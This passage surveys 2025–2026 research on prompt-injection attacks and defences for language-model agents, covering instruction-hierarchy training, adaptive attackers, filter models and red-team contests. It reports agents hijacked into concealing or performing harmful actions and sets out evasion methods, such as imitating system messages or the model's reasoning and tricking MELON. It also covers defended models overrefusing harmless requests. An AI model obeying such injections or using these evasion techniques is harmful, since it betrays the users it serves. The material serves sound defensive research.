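In March 2026 OpenAI again trained models on its hierarchy, this time with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) names three pitfalls of the obvious approach. First, a model may fail because the task is too complicated, and it then gets a low score even though it ranked the instructions correctly. Second, some conflicts between instructions are a matter of opinion, and a language model used as the judge makes mistakes. Third,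 a model can earn a high score through useless shortcuts, such as refusing every question about passwords to avoid leaking one.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, designed a training set to avoid all three. They define the correct behaviour by starting with every possible response, B₀, and going through the sources from the highest rank down. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source i allows, then:

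Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the developer requires valid JSON, a structured data format, and the user wants the content in Danish, the model can do both by writing the JSON's content in Danish. If the user demands plain prose instead of JSON, no response can satisfy both, so the model follows the developer's requirement.

Read literally, this rule applies only when instructions contradict each other. An instruction to forward last month's invoices does not contradict a request to summarise the night's mail, so the rule blocks it only if a higher-ranking message restricts what the assistant may send. Wallace and colleagues count unrelated instructions as misaligned, so their definition covers this case directly.

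Each IH-Challenge task has a simple high-ranking instruction (such as to include a certain word or keep a PIN secret), an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a Python script that checks the response. The script tests only the high-ranking requirement, so it remains valid whatever an attacker writes in the slot. Some tasks combine two to six requirements, and others ask the model to extract an item in a strict format. Another group guards against the shortcut of refusing, using requests that look forbidden but are allowed, for example because the instructions describe the password as not confidential. A model that refuses these requests fails the task.

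During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, receives the script's result and revises the message until it stops or uses up its budget, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

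| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| System against user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| System against developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
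| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older model o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The model earned its perfect score on the internal injection test against a fixed set of attacks. The last two lines show real declines after the training. The chat questions represent actual ChatGPT conversations, and the preference score is meant to reflect whether users like a response's style. OpenAI lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", which describes the science scores more accurately.

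When Guo and colleagues left out the special tasks meant to discourage refusal, robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, so the model trained without them would have looked better on a test of robustness alone. But it scored much lower on harmless requests (0.831 instead of 0.950) and on helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations (0.613 instead of 0.773).

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5 Mini-R, although they made more attempts per task against GPT-5 Mini-R. The researchers then trained an attacker model against the finished GPT-5 Mini-R, and the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training.

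Two smaller projects returned to preference pairs. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and builds the severity of a violation into the loss, so that overriding a platform's safety rule counts for more than a minor breach at a lower rank. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs conflicting text-processing instructions and produces both responses by running code. If one message says to sort a list and another says to reverse it, a program can compute the right and wrong answers exactly, without a human or a model to judge them.

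### A score for each token

DPO and most reinforcement learning methods evaluate a response as a whole. But a hijacked assistant often does the user's task correctly, such as summarising an email, and then carries out the attacker's request too. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, August 2026) scores each token separately to deal with such mixed responses.

Their method is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and a teacher model rates them. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the original. The student receives an input with a planted instruction and writes a response z₁, z₂, and so on. The teacher receives the same input without the planted instruction, and the software computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been for it. The feedback on token t is:

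Aₜ = log p_ref(zₜ | clean input, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) − log p_θ(zₜ | attacked input, z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

Suppose one email moves a meeting to Tuesday and another contains the stranger's request to forward the invoices. The student's response mentions "Tuesday" in the summary and later contains the word "forwarding". The probabilities might be as follows:

| Token | Student, with the injection | Teacher, without it | Feedback A |
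|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 0.50 | 0.60 | log(0.60/0.50) ≈ +0.18 |
| "forwarding" | 0.40 | 0.001 | log(0.001/0.40) ≈ −5.99 |

The update makes "Tuesday" slightly more likely in that place and "forwarding" much less likely. A method that gives the whole response a single bad score would make both less likely, even though "Tuesday" was correct. The teacher doesn't need to resist injections, because its input never contains one. The method also needs no separate judge, because the researchers planted the instruction themselves and can leave it out of the teacher's input. The average of −A over the student's own responses measures the distance between the student's behaviour on the attacked input and the original model's behaviour on the clean input, and training reduces that distance.

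The teacher's predictions also depend on the tokens the student has already written. Once the response contains "forwarding the", even the teacher will give a high probability to a noun such as "invoices", so the strongest correction should fall on the first few words of the departure, where it would be most useful.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on about 19,000 examples from the same source as Meta-SecAlign's. They compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. In their GRPO training, a judge model gave each whole response a single score, so the GRPO results do not measure how well IH-Challenge's scripted tasks work. PISmith, the strongest attack in the comparison, trains a separate attacker model against each defence. The first four lines show attack success, where lower is better,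 and the last three show usefulness.

| Measure | Original | Meta-SecAlign | GRPO | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, six static attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| SEP, imitation of the model's own turn markers | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| SEP, PISmith | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| AgentDojo, static attack | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| AgentDojo, user's task done, no attack | 92.8% | 92.8% | 82.5% | 90.7% |
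| AgentDojo, user's task done under attack | 74.0% | 90.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Average of seven usefulness scores | 88.1% | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.1% |

The result against PISmith is impressive, since Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection there. The agent results are much less clear. AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attacker tasks to make 949 test cases, so the difference between 5.5% and 4.7% is about eight cases. GRPO had the lowest attack success rate but completed fewer user tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, SecOPD completed 79.8% of user tasks, compared with 90.7% for Meta-SecAlign. On the tasks that use the messaging service Slack, SecOPD completed only 50.5% under attack, and 24.8% of the attacks succeeded.

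SecOPD's small advantage over Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo also depends on the test conditions. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.2% for Meta-SecAlign on the same base model, which is less than half the rate Peng and colleagues report for it and below SecOPD's 4.7%. Chen and colleagues switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, whereas Peng and colleagues left it on in their AgentDojo runs. Peng and colleagues also gave SecOPD and GRPO twice as much room for text as the other two models. With differences this large, the AgentDojo results do not establish which method protects agents better.

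SecOPD had some odd side effects. Peng and colleagues read the responses to 46 mathematics problems that the grading software had marked right for the original model and wrong for the SecOPD version. Only four of the SecOPD version's responses contained faulty mathematics. In 20 others, the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. Another ten stopped before giving a complete answer, and the remaining 12 contained a correct answer that the software had marked wrong.

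Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, apply the idea of a clean reference to the preference loss. DPO keeps the new model close to a frozen copy of the starting model, and they argue that this works against security. DPO gives the frozen copy the attacked input, so the loss ties the new model to behaviour that the training should remove. SecPO gives the frozen copy the clean input instead and leaves the rest of the DPO formula unchanged.

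Suppose an injection lowers the original model's log-probability for the right response by 20 and raises that of the wrong one by 40. Once training has exactly cancelled this shift, the DPO margin is 0.1 × 60 = 6, and the pull on the weights has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.002, so DPO has almost stopped changing the model. SecPO's margin is then 0, and its pull is still 0.5. SecPO therefore keeps training the model longest on the examples where the original model was easiest to mislead.

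SecPO also trains on stronger attacks. For each example, an attacker model proposes eight injections in each of 30 rounds, a judge scores the results, and the training uses the best of the 240. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B. PISmith succeeded against that model in 1.8% of cases. On AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Average usefulness on six benchmarks hardly changed. Training on the stronger attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

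### Shortcuts in place of the rule

A model can pass these tests without having learned to rank its sources, as SecAlign's tendency to ignore the last instruction showed. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of open-weight models, trained with StruQ or SecAlign. They used only harmless inputs and varied one surface feature at a time.

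The clearest finding is that Mistral models trained with SecAlign or StruQ answered the first question in a prompt far more often than the second. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt and counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, including when the response was blank or garbled. With SecAlign, the model failed to answer 1.1% of first questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 89.6% of second questions. With StruQ, the rates were 2.4% and 62.2%. Accuracy on the second question was 3.8% with SecAlign, compared with 48.6% for the undefended model. When prompts contained five questions, the undefended model's response rate stayed steady throughout, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question on.

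The study's headline figure of 90% refusal on second questions comes from Llama, whose results are harder to interpret than Mistral's. The Llama prompt put the second question in the message type reserved for untrusted data, where both defences train a model to ignore instructions. Leaving the question unanswered is therefore arguably the right behaviour, even though the system message asked for both answers. The Mistral prompt avoids this problem by putting both questions in the user's turn.

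Li and colleagues also tested whether words common in attacks, such as "override", trigger refusals when they appear in harmless text. They report increases in refusals of up to 50 percentage points, but the largest increases came from separate filter models. The fine-tuned models' refusal rates were at most about 12 points higher than those of their undefended versions, and SecAlign on Mistral refused none of the prompts. The test also asked the models to judge whether a prompt was an injection rather than answer it. The evidence that fine-tuned defences react to trigger words is therefore much weaker than the evidence on position.

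The third claim is that the defences damage performance on subjects missing from their training data. Average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, three of the four averages reported for defended models match those from the two-question test to within rounding, so they may reflect the position effect again. Chen and colleagues varied the position of the planted instruction and found only small losses on general-knowledge tests, which suggests that better training data can prevent much of this damage.

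The planted instructions used in training can also be too easy to recognise because of what they ask for. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a request to read a weather forecast and answer "True" or "False" to a question about it. A typical planted instruction asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. The model can learn to reject 98 because it looks nothing like a sensible answer, but still answer "False" when an attacker wants it to. A real attacker might want a plausible wrong answer like this, for example to make a shopping assistant recommend Product 3 instead of Product 1.

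LocalAlign asks a language model to write instructions that would produce a wrong answer as close as possible to the right one. It first trains the model it is protecting with an existing method such as Meta-SecAlign, then trains it on these harder examples, giving more weight to those closest to the right answer. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 45.0% to 7.0%, and that of adapted attacks that did not use gradient search from 56.0% to 9.0%. Gong and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, with 8 and 4 billion parameters.

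Other results support the idea that injections are harder to resist when they are close to the user's task. In 481 agent tests with such injections, such as a request for a plausible but wrong diagnosis during a medical consultation, Meta-SecAlign followed the attacker in 55.1% of cases and *SecPO* in 12.3%. Over all 1,838 cases in that benchmark, the rates were 45.9% and 7.6%. SecPO's training did not specifically target close cases, so training on attacks with stronger wording seems to help with them too, but they remained harder.

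Chang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Enemy*, widen the training data further with a method called InstruCoT. They plant instructions in the user's message, in the outside data, in both, or in an otherwise empty context. The instructions range from requests close to the application's purpose to attempts to extract private data or produce harmful content. The model learns to write an analysis before answering, in which it lists every instruction it finds, decides whether each conflicts with the system prompt, and states which it will follow. Clean examples with the same kind of analysis discourage it from refusing everything.

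Averaged over four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, InstruCoT resisted 92.5% of attempts to change the model's behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to obtain harmful output. Chang and colleagues found no loss of usefulness. The hardest injections for this approach are probably those that fit the application's purpose, since forwarding invoices is normal for an email assistant and need not conflict with its system prompt. The analysis also makes every response longer, but a monitor can read it. SecOPD instead trains the model to reason as if the injection were absent, and Peng and colleagues warn that this could weaken detectors that look for signs of an attack in the model's reasoning.

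## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested Gemini 2.5, which they had trained to resist prompt injection, on 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0. Those injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran their attack software against Gemini 2.5 itself. In a scenario where a calendar invitation tries to extract the user's passport number, the software found an injection that worked 94.6% of the time. The researchers concede that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

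Any fixed list of attacks can mislead in this way, because the listed attacks worked against some older model and the people who build a new defence have often seen the list or trained on similar attacks.

### The attacker's loop

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates the method that generates them before the next round. If the goal is to make the email assistant forward an invoice, a candidate that makes it send the invoice to the wrong address has failed, but a score with partial credit marks it as a near miss, and the next round can start from there.

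Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which wording changes make the output the attacker wants more likely. Reinforcement learning trains a separate attacker model on its own successes and failures. In search methods, a language model repeatedly rewrites the best attacks found so far. In human red-teaming, people write and revise the attacks themselves.

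Gradient-based attacks need the most access to the model and are currently unreliable. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) replaced the gradient with random choices in an attack on a small open-weight model, and the attack worked about as well as before.

Adapting to a defence does not always help the attacker. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks against each of eight defences for Gemini 2.0. The adaptive version did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations, but in the other eight, injections written for the undefended model worked better. The researchers suspect that some defences give poor feedback to the attack's search for effective injections without removing the weakness. A defence that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

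### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source and tells the model which to trust | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% success |
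| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt against jailbreaks | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a data field | Success in every case |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on pairs of right and wrong responses | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter models | Above 90% success |
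| PIGuard | Separate filter model | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions in two runs | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks. The static attacks in AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Many of the adaptive attacks that beat trained models imitated system messages. Others presented the attacker's task as a step the user's task required, so repeating the user's request did not help.

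MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, text from an outside source probably caused the call. An attacker who knew this could write an injection that triggers the call only in the run with the user's real request.

More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while in every case at least one person succeeded. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical human attacker is better than the program.

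The experiment proves that these defences have weaknesses, because the attacks worked. Its results cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, since they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take.

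### Filter models

PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are small language models that estimate how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack. Their developers fine-tuned them on harmless prompts mixed with known jailbreaks and injections. The application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, does the same job, but its design is not public.

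A filter can be added without retraining the main model, but it is also a neural network, and an attacker can search for text that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the filter's score after each attempt, which a stranger sending an email would not normally see. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires deleting a certain file. A filter without access to the company's policies can block such notes only by also blocking many genuine ones.

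Filters can fail on long documents even when the attacker doesn't adapt. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on synthetic papers, CVs, code reviews and email threads, many of them thousands of tokens long. The injections were fixed messages written as if from an authority, such as an IT administrator. On email threads, the first version of PromptGuard flagged only 1% of harmless threads but missed 98% of the injections. The second version missed none but flagged 95% of harmless threads, which would make an email assistant nearly unusable.

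Liu and colleagues also tested the smaller Meta-SecAlign model, which has 8 billion parameters. Attacks on it succeeded at most 1% of the time on three older benchmarks with short texts, but 78% of the time on the long documents. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to text length, but the choice of attack may explain part of it, because the 78% matches their average result for messages posing as an authority, their strongest hand-written attack.

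Filters still stop some careless attackers cheaply. Nasr and colleagues call them a useful but limited part of a broader defence.

### An attacker that learns from rare successes

PISmith, the attack later used to test SecOPD and SecPO, uses reinforcement learning and needs only the target's outputs. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) explain in *PISmith* why earlier attempts of this kind had stalled. The attacker model writes a batch of injections, and each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then favours the injections that scored above the batch average. If every injection fails, every score equals the average and the attacker learns nothing. Once one succeeds, the attacker tends to copy it until all its attempts look alike.

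Yin and colleagues made two changes. They rewarded variety while successes were scarce, and they gave rare successes more weight. Against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, averaged over 13 benchmarks, the changes had a large effect:

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 4–7% |
| Search with a language model | 11–21% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 5% |
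| With extra weight for rare successes only | 9% |
| With a reward for variety only | 57% |
| PISmith, with both changes | 87% |

PISmith succeeded in practically every case within ten attempts, although it had trained on only 100 examples from one benchmark. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same attacker model and data, had a 5% success rate and would have made Meta-SecAlign look safe. People who test their own defences can therefore be misled even when they use an adaptive attack.

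Yin and colleagues then used PISmith to attack seven other defences, all protecting the same 4-billion-parameter model. None was both useful and robust. The defences that preserved ordinary performance were easy to break, and those that resisted better also blocked a lot of harmless text. These results cover eight existing defences, mostly tested on one small model, so they don't show that every defence must make this trade-off. SecOPD and SecPO have since held PISmith to single-digit success rates with little loss of usefulness.

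Agents were harder to attack. On AgentDojo, where the agent must call the right tool with the right details, PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. After PISmith was trained on a wider range of tasks, it succeeded in 52%, so the first result mostly reflected its limited training.

### A check in ordinary code

All these defences rely on a neural network to interpret the attack correctly. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared several such defences with a few lines of ordinary code. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker built on the same model then tried to extract them with ten attacks per round, keeping and rewriting the best. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000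 attacks.

| Configuration | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| No defence | 9 |
| Screening of the input by fixed patterns and a classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Prompt text that ranks the system above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output check | None in 500 |
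| Output check alone | None in 500 |
| All defences including the output check | None in 500 |

The output check blocks any response that contains pieces of the system prompt. In repeated runs, the two configurations that included it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Deep and colleagues conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries because the model cannot.

The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scoring program and the output check both searched responses for exact pieces of the system prompt, so a response that passed the check could hardly count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would have missed the token if the model had encoded it or spelled it out letter by letter. The result does support the narrower claim that no wording can make a program break a rule it can apply exactly. For the email assistant, a program can apply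 "send only to these addresses" exactly, but not "do not reveal anything confidential".

The study's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is also too strong. With every defence except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, and leaking one complete secret would have scored 0.30. The configuration that ranked the system above the user used only a line of prompt text, not a model trained on such a ranking. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

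Most attacks achieved almost nothing for dozens or hundreds of rounds, and then one extracted nearly everything. After 25 rounds, the configuration with security rules at both ends had leaked only scraps of text, in 0.4% of attacks, so a test that stopped there would have missed its later failure.

### Training against attacks that keep changing

To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues used automated attacks to generate thousands of successful injections, then inserted them into varied conversations. They produced the right responses by adding a warning to the prompt and keeping only answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They then trained the model on these answers without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

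The table shows how often each attack's best injection stole a passport number. Shi and colleagues measured this on conversations the attacker had not seen.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in natural language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Attacker model with a critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
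| Search over random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points. Nearly all the protection against strings of random tokens carried over to the calendar tool, but almost none of the protection against the best natural-language attack did. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training, because the two models also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions well can also follow an attacker's instructions well.

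Adding the warning back at the end of the prompt reduced the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced the rate for Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so it provided most of the protection in this scenario. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which could also stop the model from sending a passport number to the user's travel agent.

In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained an attacker model together with several defender models. It rewarded the attacker for valid injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's particular weakness. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, could change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It could query the defender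 a limited number of times, and sometimes saw the defender's whole output and token probabilities.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. In a repeat of an earlier red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in tests using strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had held back from training. Wallace and colleagues point out that the exercise exaggerates the danger from real attackers because it ran with all system-level protections switched off. But it may also understate the danger, because GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red.

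### Swarms of agents

Google DeepMind tested its newer models with a different attacker in November 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work on each injection in eight teams of two. The agents saw how close each attempt had come to succeeding, posted notes on a shared whiteboard and consulted rankings of the best attempts so far. Each agent could test 20 candidates, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario.

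The injections in the 100 scenarios had deliberately harmless goals. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injection tries to make the assistant record a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to test whether a model obeys outside text when it cannot rely on recognising an action as dangerous. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The first four results columns cover 150 attempts, and the last covers all 320.

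| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
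| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Newer Gemini models resisted attacks much better, while the three open-weight models that ranked lowest hardly resisted at all. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack until it faced an attacker as capable as itself. Against that attacker, it withstood 150 attempts in 87 of 100 scenarios, but the attacker's successes more than doubled when it was given over twice as many attempts.

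Kurakin and colleagues link an attacker's success to its general capability, and especially to its skill at exploiting software flaws. The link is plausible but rests on few models. The three Flash attackers did about equally well, and nearly all of the improvement came with Gemini 4 Argon. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the test of software exploits and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, yet they were about equally successful as attackers. Because one model is far ahead of the rest, it is impossible to tell from these data whether success rises steadily with capability or jumps at a threshold.

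The figures may also be too low, because the agents began with a fixed collection of strategies prepared on an older Gemini model. When they started with no strategies but could reuse successful ones from earlier scenarios, Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of scenarios instead of 66%. On the other hand, the figures may overstate the danger in practice. A model that records an unwanted blood pressure reading might still refuse to forward invoices, and the main tests were run with Google's protections outside the model switched off.

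### What a real attacker can do

A stranger who emails someone else's assistant usually sees neither a score nor the assistant's reasoning, and cannot try 320 times unnoticed. Such feedback helped attackers in the experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but did so in 8% of scenarios when it could read the reasoning.

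Attackers without access to the target can practise on another model, but this often fails. Hofer and colleagues tested GPT-5 with injections that a gradient method had tuned on a small open-weight model, and fewer than 2% worked. Searching directly on GPT-5 produced injections that worked about 5% of the time. In the best case, at least one of four separate searches succeeded for 30% of the task pairs. Injections meant to work for many tasks never worked on GPT-5 in travel booking, which the search had not covered.

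However, an attacker can often open an account with the same service and practise there. The attacker can then send one effective injection to thousands of inboxes. Shi and colleagues therefore designed their attacks to work across many conversations. They spent less than $10 to create a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0.

Defences can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed 39 rounds to defeat the weakest defence and 277 to defeat the strongest of those it broke. When each model attacked a copy of itself without added defences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak and GPT-5.4 took ten, though Claude may have been the weaker attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on rented hardware does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does.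 But requiring more attempts still helps a provider that watches for repeated attacks, because each attempt is another chance to notice the attacker and close the account. It helps much less with an open-weight model, which an attacker can practise on in private.

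## Contests, developers' tests and real attacks on deployed agents

Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, ran a public contest with $40,000 in prizes, sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

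### An open competition

Each scenario began in the middle of a conversation between a user and an agent. The participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page, and the agent then took its next turn. In one scenario, the user asked for urgent emails, and the participant used a marketing message to try to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply hid this.

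Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents did something harmful, because an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those cases. Participants could also read the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the success rate was higher among submissions (12.8%) than among all attempts (3.2%).

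Although only one attempt in 200 worked against Opus 4.5, participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks on each model kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers were not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore learn little. One family of attacks, which posed as the control panel of a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small wording changes. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the model's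 own reasoning. This fits what Ye and colleagues found in their agent tests, although most models in the contest ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

An expert who concentrated on one model could exceed the average rate reported for it, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The paper therefore goes too far in calling its rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability within a single turn. It calls them that because participants, unlike most real attackers, saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

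### Newer models and the problem of comparing them

Gray Swan turns successful attacks from its contests into a benchmark and updates it as new rounds finish. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

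Gray Swan tested the models under unequal conditions. It ran the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but with the filters that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model faced only attacks written for other models, so the absolute attack success rates are probably too low. The ranking may also be out of date, because Gemini 4 Argon resisted Google DeepMind's agent swarms far better than Gemini 3.7 Flash did.

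According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The model therefore failed on 2.87% of the indirect injections, the kind that matters for an assistant reading strangers' mail. This rate can't be compared with the 0.1% for Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different attacks.

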